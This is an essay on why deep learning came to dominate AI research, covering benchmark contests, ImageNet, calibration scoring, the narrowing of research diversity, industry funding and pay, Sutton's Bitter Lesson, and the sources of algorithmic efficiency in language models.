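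The 1988 test was fairer because the bureau gave every team the same 300 sentences from 12 speakers and a standard scoring program, and had settled such details as whether "San Diego" was one word or two. BBN's word error rate fell from 7.5 per cent in October 1987 to 3.4 per cent in mid-1988, though on different sentences. Faster computing helped by letting BBN's researchers try many more settings. They had written their first version for a Lisp machine, a computer designed for symbolic AI, and the new version ran about ten times faster on an ordinary workstation.

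Carnegie Mellon's own choice is even better evidence, because a laboratory with expertise in both knowledge engineering and statistical learning chose the statistical approach for the harder task of understanding any speaker. Reddy, in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, reported that the laboratory had tried both and continued with its statistical system, Sphinx. Lee, Hon and colleagues (1989), in *The SPHINX speech recognition system*, gave its word accuracy as 96 per cent with a grammar that limited which words could follow each other, and 82 per cent without one.

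The tests also showed that some expert knowledge made the systems worse. Schwartz and colleagues were surprised to find that BBN's system worked best with only one pronunciation per word. When Carnegie Mellon took their advice and removed the alternative pronunciations from Sphinx, the system improved dramatically. The trained models already captured most of the variation, and extra pronunciations made different words easier to confuse. Human knowledge was still useful, since both systems used dictionaries that people had prepared, but experts could not tell which knowledge would help without measuring.

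Koch and Peterson say the contests persuaded many researchers that a score could settle disputes that decades of argument had not, and that statistical methods would keep improving with more data and computing power. Similar contests spread to translation, document search and computer vision. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put online a collection of datasets that anyone could use to compare methods. Eventually, researchers almost needed a record score to publish at the main machine learning conferences.

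### What an accuracy table leaves out

Accuracy did not become the only criterion at once. The editor of the field's first journal, Pat Langley, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluations as well as experiments. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Over time, tables of final accuracy largely replaced these curves. Some invented results show what this can hide:

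| Training examples per category | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 40% |
| 100 | 80% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 92% |

A learning curve would show all three rows, and a hospital with 50 cases of a rare disease would probably choose method A. An accuracy table would usually show only the last row, where B wins, so whoever chooses the size of the dataset helps decide which method wins.

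Simplicity also lost its importance. In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced "probably approximately correct" learning, a theory of how many examples a program needs. In the simplest case the program chooses from a list of H possible rules, one of which is perfect, and picks any rule that fits all its training examples. To have an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

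(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. With a million possible rules, about 370 examples guarantee an error rate below 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. A shorter list needs fewer, which gave researchers a mathematical reason to prefer simple models.

If each of AlexNet's 60 million weights takes 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 1.92 billion possible networks, and the formula requires about 27 billion examples for the same guarantee. AlexNet was trained on little more than a million, yet it worked. The theory gives a number of examples that is enough, not the minimum needed, so AlexNet's success did not contradict it, but it did make the guarantee irrelevant in practice. The theorist Rishi Sonthali told Koch and Peterson that modern machine learning researchers had decided to "just make it bigger", and "somehow nothing bad happened".

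Accuracy tables also don't measure how well people can understand a method's decisions. Decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions, were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s partly because people could read them. Support vector machines became popular in the mid-1990s because they combined good accuracy with mathematical guarantees. Different methods were popular at different times, and none gained a large lead. Researchers scored methods by accuracy for 25 years before deep learning became dominant, so accuracy scoring alone was not enough to make it dominant.

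### How ImageNet changed the contest

Deep learning did pull ahead on ImageNet, a benchmark that Fei-Fei Li began at Princeton in 2007. Her previous dataset had about 9,000 images in 101 categories. For ImageNet, she took WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, and removed verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns, which left about 22,000 kinds of object. Her team collected candidate pictures with Google's image search, and people had to check each one.

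Understanding AI recounts that Li first planned to hire students, but calculated that the work would take them more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final set. One mentor told Li she had taken the idea too far, and the conference where she presented ImageNet in 2009 gave it only a poster.

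Li then used part of the dataset for a contest, with 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. Each category had about 1,400 images, compared with about 90 in her earlier dataset, so the contest compared how methods performed with much more training data per category. A program could make five guesses for each image, and the organisers counted its answer as right if any guess was correct.

The winning scores barely improved between 2010 and 2011. Then in 2012 AlexNet got 15 per cent of the images wrong, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Koch and Peterson describe its architecture as nearly identical to that of a network LeCun built in 1989, which was about 6,000 times smaller. AlexNet's main advance was scale, though it also used some newer techniques, such as randomly switching off units during training so that the network would not depend too heavily on any of them.

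Support vector machines had won the contest twice under the same scoring, so the organisers had not designed it to favour neural networks. The result showed that neural networks could use a large dataset and a fast chip far better than the other entrants could, but not that they would have won with 20 images per category or that they were easier to understand or control.

The ImageNet contest mattered partly because many researchers distrusted neural networks. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson said that without benchmarks like ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might still not have accepted it. A delay is plausible, but permanent rejection is very unlikely because Geoffrey Hinton's group had already obtained surprisingly good results on speech in 2009, and neural networks were improving at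 reading handwriting.

Large datasets would probably have arrived without Li, though perhaps later. The web had already made pictures plentiful, and Mechanical Turk had made labelling cheap. Researchers soon found that text didn't need labels, because a network can learn by predicting the next word of an existing document. Any book or web page could then serve as training data. ImageNet affected when deep learning took over, but language models did not depend on it for their data.

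### Did the scores neglect safety?

None of these contests scored methods on whether they were readable, provable, well calibrated or easy to limit. The field therefore chose deep learning without regard to most of what would make it safe.

Career incentives then reinforced the choice. Koch and Peterson argue that when publication depends on a record score, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best method. A researcher whose method is easier to understand but five points less accurate has little to publish. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats their suggestion that narrow scoring helps explain why Bayesian networks and support vector machines faded after the deep learning boom.

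Other sciences judge methods differently, so they offer a rough comparison. *From inference to prediction* (2026) found that logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome, remains well established in medicine, which it attributes to differences in how fields validate their methods. But it also found that the use of such methods has been growing more slowly than science as a whole, while the use of deep learning has been growing faster. A field's standards can therefore help keep an interpretable method in use, but they don't fully protect it from competition.

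One argument for benchmark scores is that they replaced reputation and impressive demonstrations, which funders had used to judge AI before 1987 and which gave no weight to safety. Accuracy tests exposed the weakness of rule-based speech recognition, which arguments had failed to do. Accuracy is also part of safety, because a system that mishears an order is dangerous even if an engineer can read every rule that led to the mistake.

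This disagreement became public in 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in a NeurIPS speech because researchers understood so little about why it worked. LeCun replied that rejecting better-performing methods for lack of theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light. This is a good defence of using deep learning to label photographs, but it is less convincing for systems whose rare failures could be catastrophic, because average accuracy is a poor guide to such failures. Nobody selected methods for safety, but that does not show that a safer method lost to deep learning.

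### What a different score would have favoured

Suppose the ImageNet contest had also scored calibration, by requiring each program to output the probability that its five guesses included the right answer. One common penalty is the average of (p − y)², where p is that probability and y is 1 if the guesses included the right answer and 0 if they didn't. Another is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the program gave to the outcome that occurred.

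The table uses the real 2012 accuracies but invented confidence levels, and assumes that each program states the same confidence for every image.

| Program | Right | Stated confidence | Squared penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident AlexNet | 85% | 99% | 0.147 | 0.70 |
| Calibrated runner-up | 74% | 74% | 0.192 | 0.57 |
| Calibrated AlexNet | 85% | 85% | 0.128 | 0.42 |

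Even a badly overconfident AlexNet would have won under the squared penalty, but it would have lost to the runner-up under the logarithmic penalty, which punishes confident mistakes more harshly. AlexNet's developers could then have lowered its stated confidence to match its accuracy on images held back from training, and it would have won under both penalties. A calibration score would probably have led people to build better-calibrated neural networks, and would have favoured another method only where accuracy was close or data were scarce.

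A contest for verifiability would have changed more, because it would have needed different tasks. Nobody can specify precisely what makes a photograph show a dog, so no method could have proved that its labels were correct. Organisers could have asked for a proof that tiny changes to a picture never change the label a model gives it, which is much easier to provide for a small, simple model than for one with 60 million weights. They could also have chosen problems whose answers a computer can check. Symbolic methods have long done well on these, and automated theorem provers have had a regular contest since 1996. Such contests could have brought more people and money to verifiable methods. But companies that wanted to transcribe speech or search photographs would still have had a reason to use whichever method made the fewest mistakes.

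Some recent benchmarks do score these properties. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions released in 2025, has language models state their confidence in their answers and reports their calibration error as well as their accuracy. Most of the first models tested reported high confidence in wrong answers. Verina, also from 2025, tests whether a model can write a program, a specification and a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification. The proof covers only the program, not the neural network that wrote it.

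These measures have not replaced the older habit of judging research by benchmark numbers. *Position* (2026) argues that the habit persists even though small changes in a test can alter the ranking and standard evaluations leave out drawbacks such as energy use. Humanity's Last Exam reports both calibration and accuracy, but people usually quote the accuracy score.

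## Did money and talent narrow the field?

AlexNet's win in 2012 made neural networks attractive to companies. Google bought Geoffrey Hinton's start-up in 2013 and hired Hinton and two of his students, and other technology companies soon began spending heavily on deep learning. Critics suspect that this money drew researchers away from other approaches before those approaches had a fair trial.

There is an economic reason to expect this. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) cites a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers keep improving the leading technology even when society would gain more if some of them kept developing an alternative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year's work on the leading method is sure to produce $1 million of value, while a year's work on a rival has a 5 per cent chance of producing $100 million,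 because the leading method might stop improving. A year on the rival is worth $5 million on average. But if the benefits arrive in 20 years and go to whichever companies are selling AI by then, the researcher and her employer will collect very little of that, so they choose the leading method.

### Measuring diversity

Klinger and colleagues tested whether AI research had narrowed. They downloaded 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference accepts them. The papers covered all subjects and were posted up to August 2020, so Klinger and colleagues picked out the ones about AI by their category labels and vocabulary. An algorithm then grouped words that tended to appear in the same abstracts into topics. After dropping topics that were too common or too vague, they had more than 550.

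They measured diversity in three ways, which can give very different results. Imagine three research fields whose papers cover image recognition, translation and theorem proving. Suppose the first two topics are similar, 0.2 apart, and theorem proving is 0.9 from both.

| Field | Image recognition | Translation | Theorem proving | Balance | Rao-Stirling | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
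| B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| C | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

In this simple version, balance is the chance that two papers picked at random are on different topics. The Rao-Stirling measure is the average distance between the topics of two such papers. The Weitzman measure adds up the distances in a family tree of topics, regardless of how many papers each topic has, so field C scores as the most diverse even though nearly all its papers are about image recognition.

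Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity in AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stalled from 2017. Weitzman diversity grew earlier and more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different way of finding AI papers, with another topic algorithm, and with equal numbers of papers from each year. The results were broadly the same, though diversity declined in some versions.

So research became more diverse during the first five years of the deep learning boom, which doesn't fit a simple story of narrowing. But the topics mostly reflect papers' subjects, not their methods. A neural network that reads medical scans and one that translates German count as different topics even though the method is the same, so a field can spread into new subjects while its methods converge. Topics linked to symbolic techniques did decline over the period, and statistical topics outside deep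 learning fell slightly from the mid-2010s, which fits Koch and Peterson's keyword counts.

A method can also lose share without being abandoned. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 and a rival method's share falls from 30 per cent to 10, papers on the rival still rise from 300 to 1,000. The rivals in Koch and Peterson's counts missed out on the growth but did not disappear.

### Companies and universities

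Private companies accounted for about 10 per cent of participation in AI papers, ten times their share in other subjects on arXiv. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 company papers and 1,000 other papers, all from after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on every measure.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. The researchers compared 188 organisations from 2018 to 2020, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies were narrower in all twelve estimates based on balance and Rao-Stirling diversity, but only three of those estimates were at least twice their standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Smaller universities may have done more than famous ones to keep the field diverse.

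Companies published relatively more about language, vision, advertising, recommendations and using GPUs efficiently. They published relatively less about symbolic techniques, statistical methods outside deep learning, health, and the law and ethics of AI. They did show some interest in safety, though, by specializing in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a neural network.

Company research could narrow the field even if companies write a minority of papers, because other researchers may follow their lead. Klinger and colleagues used citations as a rough measure of influence. Papers involving a company received 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers. Some of this gap arose because companies worked on popular topics, but company papers still received about twice as many citations when the researchers adjusted for topic, year and team size. About 60 per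 cent of company papers also had a university co-author, often from a leading American department.

Citations can't show whether companies changed what other people worked on. Researchers may have cited company papers because the results were better or because companies more often released reusable code. Klinger and colleagues say they did not establish cause, and suggest checking whether researchers change topics after they join a company or start working with one.

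### The move to industry

Neil Thompson, who studied industry's growing role with Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, said in an article from MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out of AI research. The change was already large by 2021:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in North America who went to industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
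| The ten largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading benchmark results from industry, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Industry has kept its lead. The United Nations University reports that companies produced over 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as model size and training data size for several of their largest systems. This secrecy makes published papers a worse guide to which methods companies are exploring. According to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $650 billion in 2026.

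Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed the careers of 42,000 American AI researchers by linking their publications to census records of their jobs and pay. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises the results. In 2001, 48 per cent of the researchers worked in industry, and by 2019, 68 per cent did. Over roughly the same period, the pay needed to be in the top 1 per cent or so of industry researchers rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while top academic pay rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The jump in industry pay began around the time of AlexNet. Researchers began leaving universities faster around 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer and the diversity of research topics stopped growing. The timing suggests a link, but many other things changed in AI at about the same time.

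*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) documents a large shift of researchers to top technology firms, using data on 150,000 computer scientists from 2005 to 2020. Researchers who moved to industry permanently published 65 per cent fewer papers a year and filed far more patents. The moves reduced the number of published papers by about 1,000 a year in AI and 2,000 a year in other areas of computer science.

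Some of the lost papers might have been about unfashionable ideas. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues, found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they joined companies. The study covered 143,000 researchers between 2000 and 2021, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature review.

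How companies hired explains at least part of this finding. They mostly chose young researchers whose papers were among the most cited, and someone hired just after her best paper will probably write a less remarkable one next, wherever she works. There is also contrary evidence. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that papers by industry teams were more likely to be highly cited and to be disruptive, meaning roughly that later work cites them instead of earlier papers.

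Both results can be true. A researcher may write less adventurous papers after joining Google than she did at university, while Google's papers are more influential than the average university's. Neither result shows that companies pulled people out of symbolic or probabilistic AI in particular. Many of the people they hired were already working on neural networks.

### How neglected were the alternatives?

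Symbolic AI had most of the money for decades, so it is hard to argue that it never got a serious try. Besides Japan's Fifth Generation project, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 (nearly $3 billion in today's money). It paid for expert systems, but also for computer vision, speech recognition and parallel computers. Britain's Alvey programme, which began in 1983, had a budget of about £350 million for knowledge-based systems, chips and software. Companies also invested, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988. Privately funded work such as Cyc continued long after that.

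In the 2000s, both researchers and companies used Bayesian methods, which use probability to update beliefs as data arrive. Graphical models were prominent at the main machine learning conferences, and Microsoft used them in TrueSkill, which estimated each Xbox player's skill, and the uncertainty of that estimate, to arrange fair matches. DARPA also spent about $150 million on CALO, a project to build an office assistant that combined machine learning with explicit reasoning. CALO involved around 300 researchers and led to Apple's Siri.

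Neural networks were much less popular with funders during that decade. Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept their research going partly through a modest programme that CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, set up in 2004. AlexNet then needed only two graphics cards. Deep learning therefore made its breakthrough with less money than its rivals had, which is strong evidence that the technology companies' spending didn't cause the breakthrough. The companies started spending on that scale because of deep learning's success.

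The case that safer alternatives were neglected is stronger for the years after 2012. In 2013, DARPA launched Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning (PPAML), which was scheduled to last 46 months. At the time, building a probabilistic model usually meant writing a custom inference algorithm, which only experts could do. DARPA wanted programmers to be able to describe the model and leave the inference to the computer, so that more people could build such models with less code. The program's manager, Kathleen Fisher, compared this to the invention of high-level programming languages.

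PPAML supported several probabilistic programming languages, including Venture, Anglican and Figaro. The MIT group behind Venture later created Gen, from which GenJAX descends. But the languages PPAML supported remained tools for specialists, while deep learning frameworks gained millions of users. The programme aimed to make models easier to write, and gave much less attention to whether they could compete with large neural networks on language or images.

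Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a program DARPA announced in 2022, is closer to what safety advocates want. It funds systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and methods for producing evidence that those systems can be trusted. One intended use is a drone that surveys a city to work out what is happening there. The program has mostly produced papers and prototypes so far, and it has not changed how the leading companies build their models.

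DARPA usually spends tens of millions of dollars on a programme of this kind. Even a $100 million programme would cost a fifteenth of what Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent on its AI laboratory DeepMind in 2019. Using the $380 billion that four companies spent in 2025 would overstate the gap in research spending, because a lot of that money went on data centres that serve customers.

Companies also put some money into the alternatives. Uber released Pyro, a probabilistic programming language, in 2017, and Google built probabilistic tools on top of TensorFlow. Uber closed its AI research laboratory in 2020, when the pandemic hurt its business. Pyro survived, but the closure shows how vulnerable a minority approach can be when it depends on a company whose main business is something else.

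"Neglected" therefore describes probabilistic methods better than it describes symbolic AI. Probabilistic methods had academic prestige and useful products, but never funding on the scale that deep learning attracted once it worked. Powerful systems designed from the start to come with guarantees have received the least funding, and most of the money dedicated to them, including that from Britain's research agency ARIA and the non-profit LawZero, is recent.

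### What researchers thought of scaling

Many AI researchers doubted that the money was going to the right place. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of these, 67 per cent were mainly in academia and 19 per cent were in corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students.

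The survey asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The question covered all current approaches, not only the language models named in the headline.

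The 76 per cent may also be based on answers from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Only 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent those on robots and other embodied AI. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62 per cent thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned as well as a person. AAAI has long been a home for symbolic AI, and academics who can't afford large models have some reason to hope that progress doesn't depend only on scale. A survey of staff at the leading companies might have produced very different results.

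Events since then have mostly contradicted the sceptics, and anyone who expected current methods to stall soon after 2024 was wrong. By December 2026 language models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed for decades to prove, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Whether this counts as "scaling up current approaches" depends on what the phrase includes. Developers made models larger, but they also trained them to reason at length and let them run code and check proofs with symbolic software. A respondent who expected scale alone to fall short could cite these additions as support. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) still argued against the idea that "scaling is all you need" and called neurosymbolic systems the most promising route to robust reasoning, explainability and trustworthiness. Progress in mathematics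 has weakened their point about reasoning much more than their point about explainability, because a model can prove a theorem even if people can't interpret its internal workings.

### Efficient focus or premature narrowing?

The obvious defence of a narrow field is that people should concentrate on what works. When thousands of researchers use the same kind of model, one researcher's improvement helps the rest, and they can share code, chips and training. Spreading the same people over ten approaches might have left each with too few to succeed. Klinger and colleagues accept that some diversity may be dysfunctional, for instance when academics stick with old methods out of habit or because they lack the skills and equipment for new ones.

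But a field can concentrate efficiently on one method and still put some resources into others. The ten-thousandth researcher on a popular approach probably adds less than the hundredth did. The tenth researcher on a rare approach may add a lot, as the few who stuck with neural networks in the 2000s did. One per cent of the four companies' 2025 spending is $3.8 billion, more than Strategic Computing spent in a decade, even after adjusting for inflation.

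The best way to tell efficient focus from premature narrowing would be to measure how quickly each method improves as its resources grow. Suppose that researchers test a leading method and two rivals on the same task, and find these error rates:

| Resources | Leading method | Rival X | Rival Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 10 units | 10% | 27% | 20% |
| 100 units | 5% | 25% | 10% |

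Rival X starts ahead of Rival Y but hardly improves, so dropping it would be sensible. Rival Y starts last but halves its errors at every step, as the leading method does, so dropping it after the first row would have narrowed the field too early. Few people have run this kind of test on symbolic or probabilistic systems, because the experiments in the bottom row are expensive and nobody has much commercial reason to pay for them.

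Career data could also help show whether the field narrowed too early. It would suggest so if researchers left probabilistic methods while results were still improving, because a company offered five times the pay or because reviewers wanted record scores, but not if they left after results had stopped improving. A funder could also choose at random among equally good proposals on minority approaches and compare the progress of those it funded with that of those it turned down. Rapid gains from small grants would mean that the field had missed easy discoveries. GenJAX's speed hints at this, though only on small problems.

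Companies may have concentrated efficiently on making AI more capable and still have spent too little on making it provable or readable, because customers pay for capability and much of the harm from a rare disaster would fall on other people.

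## What suggests that deep learning would have won anyway?

Chips, benchmarks and corporate money all helped deep learning, but they may have helped a method that was going to win anyway. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, made the best-known argument to that effect. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and reasoned roughly as follows:

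1. Computing gets exponentially cheaper, so in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, researchers have far more of it.
2. Researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs.
3. This always helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold the program back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing method that puts more computing into search (trying out many possibilities) or learning.
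5. Researchers should therefore prefer general methods that keep improving as computing grows.

An example with invented numbers shows why researchers might keep forgetting this. Suppose hand-written rules give a program an error rate of 20 per cent after one year and 18 per cent after ten. A general method starts at 40 per cent, and its error rate falls by a quarter every five years as computing becomes ten times cheaper. After ten years its error rate is still 22.5 per cent, so anyone with a three-year grant during that decade would have done better with rules. The general method only drops below 18 per cent in year fifteen.

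### Does the argument favour neural networks?

Sutton's examples don't all involve neural networks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, won by searching very deeply on special hardware. It also used a good deal of chess knowledge that its team had added with help from grandmasters. In speech recognition, hidden Markov models, a statistical method, beat hand-written rules. That win was clearer in 1988 than in the 1970s DARPA competition where Sutton places it. The best system in that competition, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, searched a network that its developers had compiled largely from hand-written knowledge.

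Neural networks later took over both fields. Deep learning now dominates speech recognition. The leading chess program, Stockfish, has used a small neural network to evaluate positions since 2020, though it still searches millions of them.

Sutton's argument favours any method that turns extra computing into better results. That includes logical search, as well as sampling methods for probabilistic programs, which give more accurate answers with more samples. The argument favours neural networks over these alternatives only if they gain more from extra computing, at least on the tasks people care about. Sutton doesn't argue in general that they do. He also leaves out general methods that used plenty of computing without a breakthrough, such as the logical search in Japan's Fifth Generation project.

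The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), objecting that convolutional networks contain human knowledge too, because people designed them on the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image. Later results mostly favour Sutton on this point, because the built-in knowledge stopped helping once there was enough data to learn it. In 2020 Google researchers applied a transformer, which has much less of that assumption built in, to images. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, and better after training on about 300 million.

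### Independent inventions

Several people invented backpropagation independently, so its invention probably didn't depend on any one of them.

The network multiplies its input, 2, by a weight of 3 to get 6, then multiplies that by a weight of 0.5 to get an output of 3. The right answer is 5, so the squared error is 4. Backpropagation starts at the output, where a small increase lowers the error by 4 times that increase. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by 6 times as much, so it lowers the error by 24 times the increase. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by the same amount (2 × 0.5 = 1), so it lowers the error by 4 times the increase. If we add a hundredth of these multiples to the weights, 0.04 to the first and 0.24 to the second, they become 3.04 and 0.74, the output rises to about 4.5, and the squared error falls to about 0.25.

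In one backward pass, backpropagation calculates how a small change to each of AlexNet's 60 million weights would affect the network's error. That pass takes about twice as much work as running the network forwards. Getting the same information by nudging each weight in turn and running the network again would take 60 million runs.

Engineers planning flight paths used a version of this calculation around 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published a general procedure for computer programs in 1970 but did not apply it to neural networks. In *Lecture 18* of a Stanford course, Finn and Anari (2020) credit Paul Werbos with using backpropagation for multi-layer networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams with popularising it in 1986. LeCun and David Parker had each described versions in 1985.

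Other people found ways to train layered networks without backpropagation. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa did so in Soviet Ukraine from 1965. Each unit combined two inputs in a simple quadratic formula, whose coefficients they set by ordinary statistical fitting. They kept the units that predicted best on data held back from the fitting, fed those units' outputs into a new layer, and stopped adding layers when the predictions stopped improving. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers, as many as AlexNet. *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (Schmidhuber, 2022) treats this work as the beginning of deep learning.

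In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron in 1980, drawing on studies of how cats see. Some of its layers worked like those of a convolutional network, and others made it less sensitive to small shifts in position, so it could still recognise a digit that had moved slightly. LeCun's 1989 network combined a similar design with backpropagation.

So the development of neural networks probably did not depend on one person or laboratory. If Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had not published in 1986, somebody else would probably have popularised backpropagation within a few years. The inventions were not fully independent, though. Many of the inventors knew about Rosenblatt's perceptron or the same research on animal vision, and backpropagation applies the chain rule, which every calculus student learns.

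Repeated discovery is also a poor guide to which method will dominate, because it happened to rival methods too. In the early 1960s Robert Gallager invented a way to correct errors in transmitted data. His method turned out to be a form of belief propagation, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s for reasoning with graphical models. And Ivakhnenko's networks preceded AlexNet by 47 years but did not come to dominate the field.

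### Ideas or computing power?

One explanation for the long delay is that neural networks look worst when computing is scarce. The pseudonymous writer gwern argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that a researcher with a small computer and little data can always get better results by adding human knowledge, so the more general method loses, attracts little research and continues to look useless. Gwern thinks that having convolutional networks in the 1970s or backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference. Researchers could have built impressive networks on supercomputers some years before 2012 if they had known the right techniques, but finding those techniques required many failed attempts, which nobody would fund until computing was cheap.

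In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tested on a small scale how much the ideas mattered by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network, which had 9,760 weights and took three days to train on 7,291 images of handwritten digits. The original images were no longer available, so he shrank similar ones from a later collection. His copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in 1989.

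Karpathy then kept the network almost the same and changed how it learned. He used a better measure of error and a newer rule for adjusting the weights, shifted the training images slightly to add variety, replaced the function that each unit applied to its input, and randomly switched off some units during training. Separately, he tried training it on about seven times as many images.

| Training images | Errors with 1989 methods | Errors with modern methods |
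|---|---|---|
| 7,291 | 82 | 32 |
| 50,000 | 54 | 24 |

Modern methods removed about 60 per cent of the errors, and extra data alone removed about a third. Karpathy judged each change on the same test digits, so he may have picked some changes that happened to suit those digits. Training with the modern methods took almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days in 1989. A laboratory could have waited that long, so better ideas would have produced a better digit reader at the time. But Karpathy expected further progress to require a larger network and a bigger computer.

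By a rough calculation, training AlexNet took about seven million times as much arithmetic as training LeCun's network. LeCun's workstation would have needed more than 50,000 years to do it. AlexNet needed about 0.7 billion multiplications to process an image, and its developers ran it about 90 times through 1.2 million images. LeCun's network needed about 64,000 multiplications per image and ran 23 times through 7,291 images.

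### Where the efficiency of language models came from

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the computing language models needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They trained small transformers, undid well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra computing each model then needed to predict text equally well. They also trained LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million weights, and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million.

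Most individual improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from LSTMs, they saved a factor of 7.9 at small scale, although multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7.

The switch to transformers mattered much more as computing grew. Transformers needed 7.9 times less computing than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. At the computing budgets of 2017, the gap was about 77 times. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the trend to 2023:

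| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| A better balance between network size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Other improvements they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The 22,000 figure is still 6.5 times the total. They suggest the gap might come from better data, other improvements they did not test, or errors in their extrapolation.

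The extrapolation is the weak point. In their experiments, the avoidable part of a transformer's prediction error fell in proportion to computing raised to the power −0.093, so halving it takes about 1,700 times as much computing. If the exponent were −0.08, halving it would take about 5,800 times as much. A small difference between two methods' exponents can therefore greatly change how much computing they need at large scale, but so can a small error in measuring those exponents. The researchers also admit that a more thorough search might have found better settings for LSTMs.

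If their estimate is roughly right, we can't credit algorithms and computing power separately. With a small budget, a decade of better algorithms may have saved only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 expected from better chips. The largest gains went to people who could afford to train large models.

This supports Sutton but complicates the case that deep learning was inevitable. LSTMs are also neural networks and could use the same data and chips. If nobody had found a better design, deep learning would have been far more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that looks unpromising in small experiments might do very well in large ones. That was once true of neural networks, and could now be true of a method nobody has had the money to scale up.

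Several other neural designs come close to transformers when they get similar computing. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers found that convolutional networks could match transformers at recognising images if both were trained with comparable amounts of computing. In 2024 Nvidia researchers trained transformers and state-space models, each with 8 billion weights, on the same 3.5 trillion pieces of text. State-space models carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text so far instead of looking back at every earlier word. The pure state-space models did well on many tasks but were worse than the transformers at copying and at learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with a few transformer layers beat the pure transformer on all 12 standard tests.

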